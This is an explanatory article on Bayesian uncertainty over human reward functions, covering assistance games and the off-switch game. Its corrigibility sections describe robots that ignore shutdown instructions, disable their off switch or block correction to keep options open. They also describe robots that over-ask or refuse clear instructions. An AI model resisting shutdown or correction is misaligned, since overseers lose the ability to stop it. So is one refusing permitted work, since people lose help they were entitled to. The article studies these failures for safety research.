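# Bayesian uncertainty over human reward functions as a safeguard against optimising the wrong objective

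## Fixed objectives and the idea of a prior over preferences

Bayesian uncertainty over human reward functions is an AI safety approach to building systems that act for people without a complete statement of what those people want. Such a system assigns a probability to each of several candidate objectives, revises the probabilities as it observes what people do and say, and chooses its actions based on the candidates that remain plausible. Researchers, several of them at the University of California, Berkeley, have developed the approach since the 2000s in response to the old engineering problem that a machine can pursue a stated objective very well and still do harm because the statement left something out.

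A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or course of action, with higher numbers meaning better. A *policy* specifies what to do in each situation. The results of actions are usually uncertain, so systems compare policies by *expected reward*, which is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. A policy that earns 10 points with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise has an expected reward of 3.

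In much of AI, a designer specifies a reward and an optimisation algorithm searches for a policy with high expected reward. Nobody can write down every movement that takes a robot through a cluttered room, but a designer can easily write down a reward for arriving. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, compares such algorithms to compilers, which turn a short description into something a machine can execute. He distinguishes two ways this approach fails. Some systems fail because the optimisation is too weak, as in fatal crashes of cars on autopilot, and better algorithms help. Others fail because the optimisation is strong and the goal is faulty, and a better algorithm makes these failures worse. His example is the recommendation system that maximises engagement and ends up promoting polarising or addictive material.

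### What happens to whatever the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this worry into a theorem. In its model, the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility (in effect, the true reward function) rises with each of them. Resources are finite, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the machine a *proxy reward*, a reward function that stands in for what the person wants but depends on only J of the L attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible. The proxy never changes, and it is the machine's only connection to the person's utility.

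If this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, since the omitted attributes may matter little. The main theorem therefore adds a condition, compactness: for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to make this condition hold. Under compactness, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem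 also shows that compactness is necessary for this general guarantee.

Their illustration is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 on each and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, utility rises, levels off and then falls, and every proxy made of two attributes ends in a loss.

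The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the first result but argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the second result's condition, compactness, is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose true utility is the sum of two features, x and y, where neither can fall below zero and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with utility 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), with utility 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot distinguish harm from benefit; the floor on y is what limits the damage. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

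Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. If so, maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing would have. This seems to me the better statement of the danger, since it requires only that the world now contains something unmeasured whose total loss no other gain could make up for. It is still a claim about the long run, because neither version specifies how fast the decline happens, and a weak or briefly run optimiser may only improve things.

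Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two repairs. In the first, the machine leaves every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, so gains on a suitably chosen proxy are real gains. In the second, a person watches and replaces the proxy at regular intervals. This ensures improvement if the proxy names the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, and the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly relative to the person's corrections. Combining the two repairs leads, under further assumptions, to the best attainable state. Neth objects that both require measuring things that designers omitted because they could not measure them. He finds it more promising to stop the machine whenever things get worse, but someone must still notice the decline, and the machine must let people switch it off.

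All these repairs rely on the human supervisor to doubt the objective, whereas the Bayesian approach builds that uncertainty into the machine as a prior over possible reward functions.

### Candidate objectives and how evidence moves them

Let theta be an unknown parameter that identifies the person's real reward function among the candidates. Theta might be a single number, such as the weight a person puts on speed against safety, or a long list of numbers. The *prior*, written p(theta), gives the probability of each candidate before any evidence is observed. Using a prior does not automatically avoid the omitted-attribute result. If every candidate leaves out the same attribute, so does their average, and a system that maximises the average is still optimising an incomplete proxy.

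To learn about theta from behaviour, the system needs a *human model*: an assumption about how likely each action is, given what the person wants. The usual choice is the Boltzmann rule, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used for this purpose:

P(a | s, theta) = exp(beta × Q(s, a; theta)) / [sum over all available actions b of exp(beta × Q(s, b; theta))]

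Here Q(s, a; theta) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards, if theta is correct. The person is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and beta sets how often. At beta = 0 the person chooses at random, and when beta is large the person almost always picks the best action. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person pursues reward without exploring and follows the same policy throughout, so the system can multiply the probabilities of separate actions.

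Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probabilities after the evidence:

P(theta | behaviour) = p(theta) × P(behaviour | theta) / [sum of the same product over all candidates]

A candidate gains probability to the extent that it made the observed behaviour more likely than its rivals did.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contains an example that can be used to work through an update. A person wants office supplies, and values a paperclip at theta and a staple at 1 − theta. The person first makes two items, then a robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. In the paper, theta can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose here that it can only be 0.8 (mostly paperclips) or 0.2 (mostly staples), each with prior probability one half, and that beta is 1.

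If theta is 0.8, two paperclips are worth 1.6 to the person, one of each 1.0, and two staples 0.4. The Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities, and Bayes' rule turns the probabilities into a posterior:

| The person makes | Probability if theta = 0.8 | Probability if theta = 0.2 | Posterior for theta = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two paperclips | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| one of each | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
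| two staples | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The robot chooses by *mean reward*, the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Before the person acts, its best choice is to make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, which is worth 50 under either candidate, while 90 of one kind is worth 45 on average. Once the person has made two paperclips, 90 paperclips are worth about 59.5 on average and the robot switches to them. If theta is really 0.2, this is a serious error, because the paperclips are worth 18 and 90 staples would have been worth 72.

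This result depends on the prior and the beta that the system assumes, even when the person stays the same. With a prior of 0.2 on the paperclip candidate, the same observation raises its probability to 0.45, and the robot makes 50 of each. With the even prior and a beta of 3, a single observation raises it to 0.97.

### From inferring goals to assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward function that an observed agent is optimising. Earlier methods returned a single reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir pointed out that behaviour is rarely consistent with only one. If an expert keeps taking an action that can lead to any of three states, a high reward at any of the three would explain it. They therefore computed a probability distribution over reward functions. On randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, their method recovered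 rewards and policies substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm did.

In the same year, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) applied a similar inference to an assistant that acts alongside the person it observes. The person's goal is hidden, and the assistant estimates it from the person's actions while choosing its own actions to reduce the overall cost. In a longer 2014 version, Fern and colleagues showed that choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable result, which in practice makes large problems intractable.

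Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, applied the idea to hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. A reinforcement learner maximises the rewards it expects to receive, and Dewey argued that one this intelligent would often act against human goals. His alternative, the value learner, maximises a utility function that it does not know at the start. Its designers have to specify what counts as evidence about that function, as the human model above does.

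Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined these ideas in 2016. They saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's reward function and then acting on the result. First, a robot that adopts the person's reward function as its own would learn, from watching people in the morning, to seek coffee for itself. The fix is to reward the robot when the person gets coffee. Second, the method assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but someone who knows that a robot is watching may prefer to teach it.

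Their formal model is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL; later authors mostly write *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot, and consists of

- a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and the probabilities with which a state and a pair of actions lead to the next state;
- a set of possible values of theta, and a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and theta;
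- a probability distribution over the starting state and theta, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

At the start, the human observes theta and the robot does not. At every step, both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without either being told to.

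The office-supplies problem shows why a person can do better by teaching the robot than by acting as if alone. Let theta again take any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and suppose it is 0.51 for this person. Acting as if alone, the person makes two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that interprets this as a simple preference for paperclips then makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 but gain 4.1, provided the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent.

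Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the human and robot can act optimally together using only the current state and the robot's posterior over theta, without the rest of the history. This makes assistance games far easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information in general, though they are still hard. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, noted that when there are several people, impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and people may have reason to mislead the robot about what they want.

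Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, has condensed the programme into three principles. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, gives them in the form they took in his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

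In earlier conference slides, Russell (2017) wrote "values" where the book has "preferences", and called behaviour the "best" source. The principles correspond closely to the game's shared reward, its prior over theta, and the human model that connects actions to theta. They also involve a moral assumption. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, adopt them as the utilitarian framing of the problem but explicitly decline to endorse it.

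The formal model requires more of the person than the principles do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the convention that both players know the starting distribution, so the human can work out what the robot will conclude from any action. It also states that the robot's update depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done had theta been different. Few users of a real system could say what prior it started from or how it interprets their actions.

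## When uncertainty about the reward changes behaviour and when it averages out

The office-supplies robot chose by mean reward, so the disagreement between its two candidates affected its choice only through their average. More generally, if a system maximises expected reward and can learn nothing more about theta, it behaves the same under a probability distribution over reward functions as it would under their mean. Uncertainty alone is therefore no safeguard, because the system optimises the mean reward as strongly as another system would optimise a hand-written proxy.

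### Why only the average matters

Call a complete record of what happens, from the first step to the last, a history, h. A policy π produces each history with some probability P(h | π), and each candidate theta gives the history a reward R(h; theta). The expected reward of the policy is an average over both candidates and histories, and the order of averaging makes no difference:

sum over theta of p(theta) × [sum over h of P(h | π) × R(h; theta)] = sum over h of P(h | π) × [sum over theta of p(theta) × R(h; theta)]

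The bracket on the right is the mean reward. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the policy that is best under the distribution is also best under the mean. p(theta) is the distribution the system uses when it plans, whether or not it has already updated that distribution.

The exchange works because P(h | π) does not depend on theta. If the history includes a person's answer to a question, its probability does depend on theta, because people who want different things give different answers. The probability then no longer factors out of the sum over candidates. The condition "can learn nothing more" rules out this case.

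Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved the equivalence for problems with finitely many states, using the fact that a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to infinitely many states, provided that total rewards are bounded. They applied the result to a method that trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can predict rewards from new behaviour. With squared error as the training loss, unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the predictions converge to the posterior mean. The policies that are best for those predictions then approach the highest expected reward possible under the full posterior, even though the system does not represent its own uncertainty.

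In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) call the equivalence well known and note that it assumes the system cannot learn more about its reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) computed a posterior over reward functions for a simulated robot. Maximising expected reward would have ignored the uncertainty in that posterior, so they used a different decision rule. Later work often discards the uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers have modelled uncertainty about preferences when learning a reward but dropped it when optimising the policy.

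### A robot and a rug

A small example shows the difference between the cases. A robot has to reach the other side of a room. Crossing the rug is worth 10 points if the owner does not mind and −10 if the owner does. Going round is worth 6 either way. The robot can also ask first, which loses it 1 point, and then cross or go round depending on the answer. The robot thinks the owner minds with probability 0.1.

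| Plan | Owner does not mind (0.9) | Owner minds (0.1) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross | 10 | −10 | 8 | −10 |
| go round | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| ask, then decide | 9 | 5 | 8.6 | 5 |

Without the option of asking, the robot crosses. A robot certain that crossing carries a fixed penalty of 2 would also cross, because crossing is worth 8 to it too. An observer could not tell the two apart, even though the first robot thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it is doing something the owner hates.

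The two robots behave differently when they can ask a question. The uncertain robot asks because doing so raises its expected reward from 8 to 8.6. The certain robot does not ask, because it expects to cross whatever the answer is, and asking would only lower its expected reward from 8 to 7. A planner that optimises for the worst case goes round without asking, because the worst answer would send it round anyway, with one point less.

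A system that is uncertain about its reward can thus become cautious in three ways. The average of the candidate reward functions may favour caution, in which case the system still acts as if it were certain of that average. The system may also choose by a criterion other than the average, or expect more evidence about the reward, and in either case this equivalence no longer holds.

### Candidates whose average is cautious

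Suppose an owner who minds would rate crossing at −50 instead of −10. The average for crossing falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is less than 6. A robot that maximises expected reward and cannot ask now goes round, even though it still assigns a probability of 0.9 to the owner not minding. A robot with no uncertainty and a fixed reward of 4 for crossing would do the same. The caution comes from one unlikely reward function with a large loss, and a designer could in principle have specified the mean reward directly. The distribution is still useful for calculating that mean, because few designers would think to include a penalty for an objection they consider unlikely.

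This route depends heavily on how the candidates' scales compare. Multiplying the original numbers in the "owner minds" column by 5 makes crossing worth −50 and going round 30. The owner's preferences stay the same, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which choices are best. Yet the average for going round rises to 8.4 and the average for crossing drops to 4, so the robot now goes round. Observing the owner may not settle which scale is right. Under the Boltzmann rule, multiplying all rewards by 5 and dividing beta by 5 leaves the probability of every action unchanged, so a person who cares more looks the same as a person who makes fewer mistakes.

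*Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty* studies agents that divide their credence among several ethical theories. In simple environments, this helped curb the extreme behaviour that came from commitment to a single theory. The paper left open how to make principled trade-offs between reward functions that have no common unit. Averaging rewards requires such a unit, and the choice of unit can change which action the agent takes.

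### Choosing by something other than the average

The proof relies on swapping the order of two averages, and a minimum cannot generally be swapped with an average. *Inverse Reward Design* used a worst-case rule, in which the robot samples several candidate reward functions from the posterior, scores each route by the lowest reward any candidate gives it, and picks the route with the highest score. The robot then steers away from places where the candidates disagree, even when their average reward there is high.

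Such a rule is attractive mainly because it needs no further evidence and no one to answer questions. In the rug example, it scores on average 2 points less than crossing and 2.6 less than asking, because the robot takes the long way round even though there is a 90% chance that its owner would have been happy for it to cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback more generally, noting that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to matter more in the end.

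Using a rule other than averaging does not guarantee caution either. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) compare ways of handling uncertainty in the learned reward models that developers use to train language models. They treat averaging as the limiting case in which the uncertainty has no effect. One rule assumes an adversary who shifts the reward distribution in an unfavourable direction, subject to a penalty for shifting it. This rule lowers the score of an answer when the reward model is uncertain about it. A Bayesian derivation gives a formula of the same form with the signs reversed, which raises the score instead. Both rules take uncertainty into account, so a developer who wants caution has to choose the pessimistic one deliberately.

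### Evidence still to come

The value of information gives a system that still maximises expected reward a reason to ask. If asking the owner did not reduce the reward, the robot could expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, compared with 8 for crossing without asking. The answer is therefore worth 1.6, and the robot should ask whenever doing so would reduce the reward by less than that. Information obtained without any loss of reward never has negative value for an agent that interprets it correctly, because the agent can always do what it would have done anyway.

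It can easily have a value of zero, though. Suppose an owner who minds would still rate crossing at 7, above the 6 for going round. The robot is as unsure as before about whether the owner minds, but no answer would change its choice, so it crosses without asking. The answer also has to depend on what the owner wants. If the owner always says "go ahead" out of politeness, asking is worth 7. *The Off-Switch Game* contains the same observation about a person who can switch a robot off. If the person decides at random, waiting is never better than the better of acting at once and shutting down. If the person tends to choose well, an uncertain robot can gain by waiting.

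Sometimes a system does not need to ask about the reward, because the evidence will arrive on its own. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the person reveals the whole reward function at a random time that the assistant cannot influence. They prove that the value of the assistant's policy is the sum of the mean reward it collects before the revelation and its ability, from its state at that time, to do well under each candidate reward function, averaged over the candidates. Their example is a driver for a ride service who has no passenger yet and waits where many likely passengers would be easy to reach.

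If the revelation has the same probability p at every step, the assistant can plan as though it had one ordinary reward function:

(1 − p) × [mean reward of the state] + p × [average, over candidates, of the best total reward attainable from the state]

It also has to multiply its discount factor by 1 − p. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the assistant can wait in either of two places. One is a dead end with a mean reward of 3 per step. Since the assistant can never leave, its average total after the revelation is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The other place has a mean reward of 2 per step, but from there the assistant could go wherever the person turns out to want, for an average total of 60. With p = 0.1, the formula gives 5.7 for the dead end and 7.8 for the open position, so the assistant chooses the open position. With p = 0.01, the figures are about 3.3 and 2.6, so it chooses the dead end.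 As p approaches zero, the formula reduces to the mean reward. The assistant has the same doubts about what the person wants in both cases, but it expects them to be resolved later when p is smaller.

Most real tasks mix these considerations. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of a household robot, which would be of little use if it had to learn how its owners want their walls painted before it would bake a cake. It should bake the cake and pause only before steps that would make it hard to satisfy some plausible preference later. Calculating such a policy is much harder than the rug example suggests. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study agents that see their reward only if they accept a penalty. Even in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, computing the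 long-term value of reward information is intractable, so the researchers use heuristics.

Deciding whether to ask a single question before a single action is more manageable. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) builds a gate for robots that use a language model to interpret instructions. The gate estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then executes it, asks about it or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected loss. The operator sets the losses, which include 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. With these losses, if the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it when the probability that it is clear is above 18/19, refuse when that probability is below 2/5, and ask in between.

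Derner fitted the gate on household instructions and tested it on the written decisions of three small language models. On new household instructions, the gate's average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs and an unguarded agent. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In two new robot settings, its advantage was statistically significant in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though it was never significantly worse. The gate also needed eleven model outputs per decision, while a direct prompt needs one.

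Derner reports a failure in which a simpler gate took its confidence only from how far ten sampled answers agreed. The answers were often unanimous, so the gate had the same confidence for a whole class of instructions. For two of the six model configurations, that confidence was below the threshold, and the gate never executed a clear instruction. A robot's uncertainty needs to vary from case to case, or the decision rule will make the same choice every time.

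An agent that expects more evidence does not always act in ways that look careful, either. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses between two rewards, one of which it can judge only through noisy observations. Waiting is often best when the two are initially hard to tell apart and observations carry little penalty. But when the agent sees better from some positions than from others, the best plan can be to approach the uncertain reward just to inspect it, even while that reward looks somewhat worse than the alternative. Approaching a reward may do no damage, but a robot might also step on the rug to learn about it.

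Keeping options open is similarly ambiguous. Turner and colleagues model a correction that arrives whatever the assistant does, but they warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might preserve its own ability to act by preventing those people from correcting it.

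## Why an uncertain system lets a person stop it

A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it usually cannot achieve the goal afterwards. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to study whether uncertainty about the reward function can outweigh this reason. They proved that it can if the person holding the switch makes good enough decisions. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and much of the later work on the game examines how far the system's corrigibility depends on simplifying assumptions.

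### The game and its first theorem

The robot is considering a single action. Let U be the value of that action to the person. The person knows U, while the robot only has a probability distribution over it, because U depends on theta. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person (for instance by disabling the off switch);
- tell the person what it would like to do, and wait;
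- switch itself off.

If the robot waits, the person either switches it off or lets it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

| The robot | Person would switch it off | Person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| waits | 0 | U |
| acts at once | U | U |
| switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U, and let E stand for the average over the robot's beliefs. Waiting is worth E[π(U) × U]. Without the person, the robot would either act, which is worth E[U], or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Its incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of these:

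Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least zero. With such a person, Δ is never negative (Theorem 1), and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

The proof compares waiting with whatever the robot would have done alone. If the action looks good on average, the robot would have acted, and waiting changes the result only when U is negative, where it replaces a loss with zero. If the action looks bad on average, the robot would have switched itself off, and waiting changes the result only when U is positive, where it replaces zero with a gain. Waiting never makes things worse in either case. The incentive comes to

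Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

This is an instance of the rule that free information never has negative value. The person's decision shows whether U is positive or negative, which is all the robot needs to decide whether to act.

In the rug example, if going round counts as zero, crossing is worth 4 with probability 0.9 and −16 with probability 0.1. The two terms are 3.6 and 1.6, so Δ is the smaller, 1.6, which is also what the owner's free answer was worth to the robot.

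Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also plotted Δ for a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a rational person, the incentive is

Δ = σ × φ(μ/σ) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. For a mean of 1, Δ is about 0.004 when the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.083 when it is 1 and 0.396 when it is 2. The robot expects the action to be equally good in all three cases, but the probability that it does harm rises from 2% to 16% to 31%. Four times the standard deviation makes the incentive more than ninety times as large.

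As the standard deviation approaches zero, so does Δ. A robot that is certain about U neither gains nor loses by waiting for a rational person, so any chance that the person will make a mistake is enough to make it act alone. In earlier work, Soares and colleagues (2015) tried to adjust a fixed utility function so that an agent would accept shutdown, but they could at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Uncertainty does better because it gives the robot a reason to keep the switch working and no reason to switch itself off, since waiting is at least as good.

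The theorem assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself whether to act.

### A person who makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a useful action or permit a harmful one. To model this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule, which for a choice between U and 0 becomes

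π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × U))

The paper divides an action's value by beta, so a larger beta means more mistakes. With beta at 1, the person wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 27% of the time and an action worth 3 about 5% of the time. Mistakes are therefore more likely when less is at stake.

Theorem 2 applies to a robot with a Gaussian belief and splits the incentive into a gain and a loss:

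Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

C is the event that the person overrules the robot, by switching it off when it would have acted or by letting it act when it would have switched itself off. If the person's decisions were unrelated to U, each overruling would on average produce a loss of |μ|, the value the robot expected from its own choice. The gain arises because people tend to overrule the robot when it is wrong. The slope of the person's policy, π′(U), is how quickly the probability of permission rises as the action gets better. When the slope is steep, the robot can learn a lot about U from the person's decision, and σ² measures how uncertain the robot still is about U.

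The formula gives these values for a mean of 1:

| Standard deviation | Δ, rational person | Gain, beta = 1 | Loss, beta = 1 | Δ, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.279 | −0.231 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 |

The robot with a standard deviation of 2 asks this person, but the two more confident robots act without asking them.

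Bypassing the person can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's uncertainty about what it should do is small, and a toddler who presses a big red button is unlikely to have noticed a fault in the driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation would lead an overconfident robot to deny a competent adult an off switch. The formula uses the robot's own estimates of σ and of the person's reliability, and nothing in the game checks them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a system should accept redirection even when its code contains errors, but these results do not guarantee that it will.

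The bell curve and the Boltzmann rule are both conveniences. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and showed that five numbers settle the robot's choice. They are the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good, its average value when it is bad, and the person's probability of deciding correctly in each case. Acting at once is better than waiting when

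P(good) × P(mistake | good) × (average gain if good) > P(bad) × P(correct | bad) × (average loss if bad)

The left side is the value lost when the person stops good actions, and the right side is the harm prevented when the person stops bad ones. In the rug example, an owner who is equally likely to err in either direction can be wrong up to about 31% of the time before the robot stops asking. An owner who never permits a bad crossing can wrongly forbid up to 44% of the good ones. For the Gaussian beliefs above, the more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person must be for it to defer. A person whose mistakes do not depend on what is at stake can err at most 0.4% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.5, 7% when it is 1 and 22% when it is 2.

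Wängberg and colleagues fit mistakes into game theory by treating a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes tries to minimise their own utility. Benavoli and colleagues call this unrealistic and object that the robot in this version never learns from the person's preferences. Both criticisms seem fair, but the five-number comparison holds however one describes the mistakes, because it is just expected-value arithmetic.

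A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful.

### Repeated decisions and costly questions

In the original game, once the robot waits, it has no further choices and stops if the person presses the switch. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) treat the switch as an instruction that the robot can follow or ignore. They also let the robot choose among several actions over many rounds, propose plans, or do nothing for a round without shutting down. They then relax the assumptions that the game has one round, that the person is rational, and that asking questions has no downside.

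Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, a and b. Action a is worth −1 and action b is worth 1, but the robot knows neither value. In the first round it proposes a, and the person tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. In a one-round game, it would now shut off and receive zero. Here it has 99 rounds left and still knows nothing about b, so it does better by doing nothing for the rest of the round and proposing b in the next one. It can earn up to 99 if b is good, and it loses nothing if b is bad because the person will reject it. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore ignores the instruction to shut off, even though it fully believes that a is not worth doing.

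This problem arises because the person has only two answers, and "shut off" is the only way to reject a proposal. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposed action but leaves the robot on. A person who knows that b is good will now answer "wait" when the robot proposes a. If the person says "shut off" instead, the robot can infer that it has nothing else worth doing, so it has no reason to stay on. This solves the problem in this example, but the person now has to judge the best of everything the robot might do later, as well as the proposed action.

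That makes mistakes more likely, because a plan with many steps and branches is harder to evaluate than a single action. Freedman and Gleave consider a person who wrongly shuts the robot off 10% of the time when its plan is good. A robot that knows this may disregard the instruction. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its plan is worth 1, with a 5% chance that it is worth −1, and the person always stops bad plans. After the robot is told to shut off, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.095/(0.095 + 0.05), or about 0.66, that the plan is good. The plan is still worth about 0.31 on average, so the robot carries it out if it can. With these numbers, the robot obeys only if it was less than about 91% sure of the plan beforehand.

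One workaround is to approve only plans in which the robot asks before every small step, since people may judge small steps reliably. A commenter on the post doubted this, because a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection could hardly tell what they would do. The bigger difficulty is that the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of steps. Each question takes up the person's time and delays the robot. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. Such a robot would be practically useless, even though it would do nothing its owner objected to.

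If the robot incurs a penalty for asking, it asks only when Δ is larger than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot with a Gaussian belief of mean 1 and standard deviation 1 no longer asks even a rational person, because the answer is worth only 0.083. It still asks if the standard deviation is 2. Benavoli and colleagues prove that with any penalty, a robot without uncertainty is no longer indifferent and never defers, even to a rational person. They conclude that people who value their role as supervisors should not penalise the robot for sending messages.

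Freedman and Gleave suggest that these failures may be mild. In their examples, a robot that fails to be corrigible typically pauses to get more information or acts fairly cautiously, and it is unlikely to carry out the proposal the person has just rejected. The robot that skips some questions because asking has a downside still shuts off when someone explicitly tells it to. They propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Gleave added in a comment that he would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. This seems right for a robot that skips questions because the answers would tell it little, but it is much less reassuring about one that asks, gets a refusal and goes ahead because it attributes the refusal to human error.

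### When the machine has private information

The person in the off-switch game knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives each side some information that the other lacks. Even though both sides still want the same result and the person is perfectly rational, the assistant sometimes does best by acting without asking.

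In their File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files. Their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth zero:

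| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

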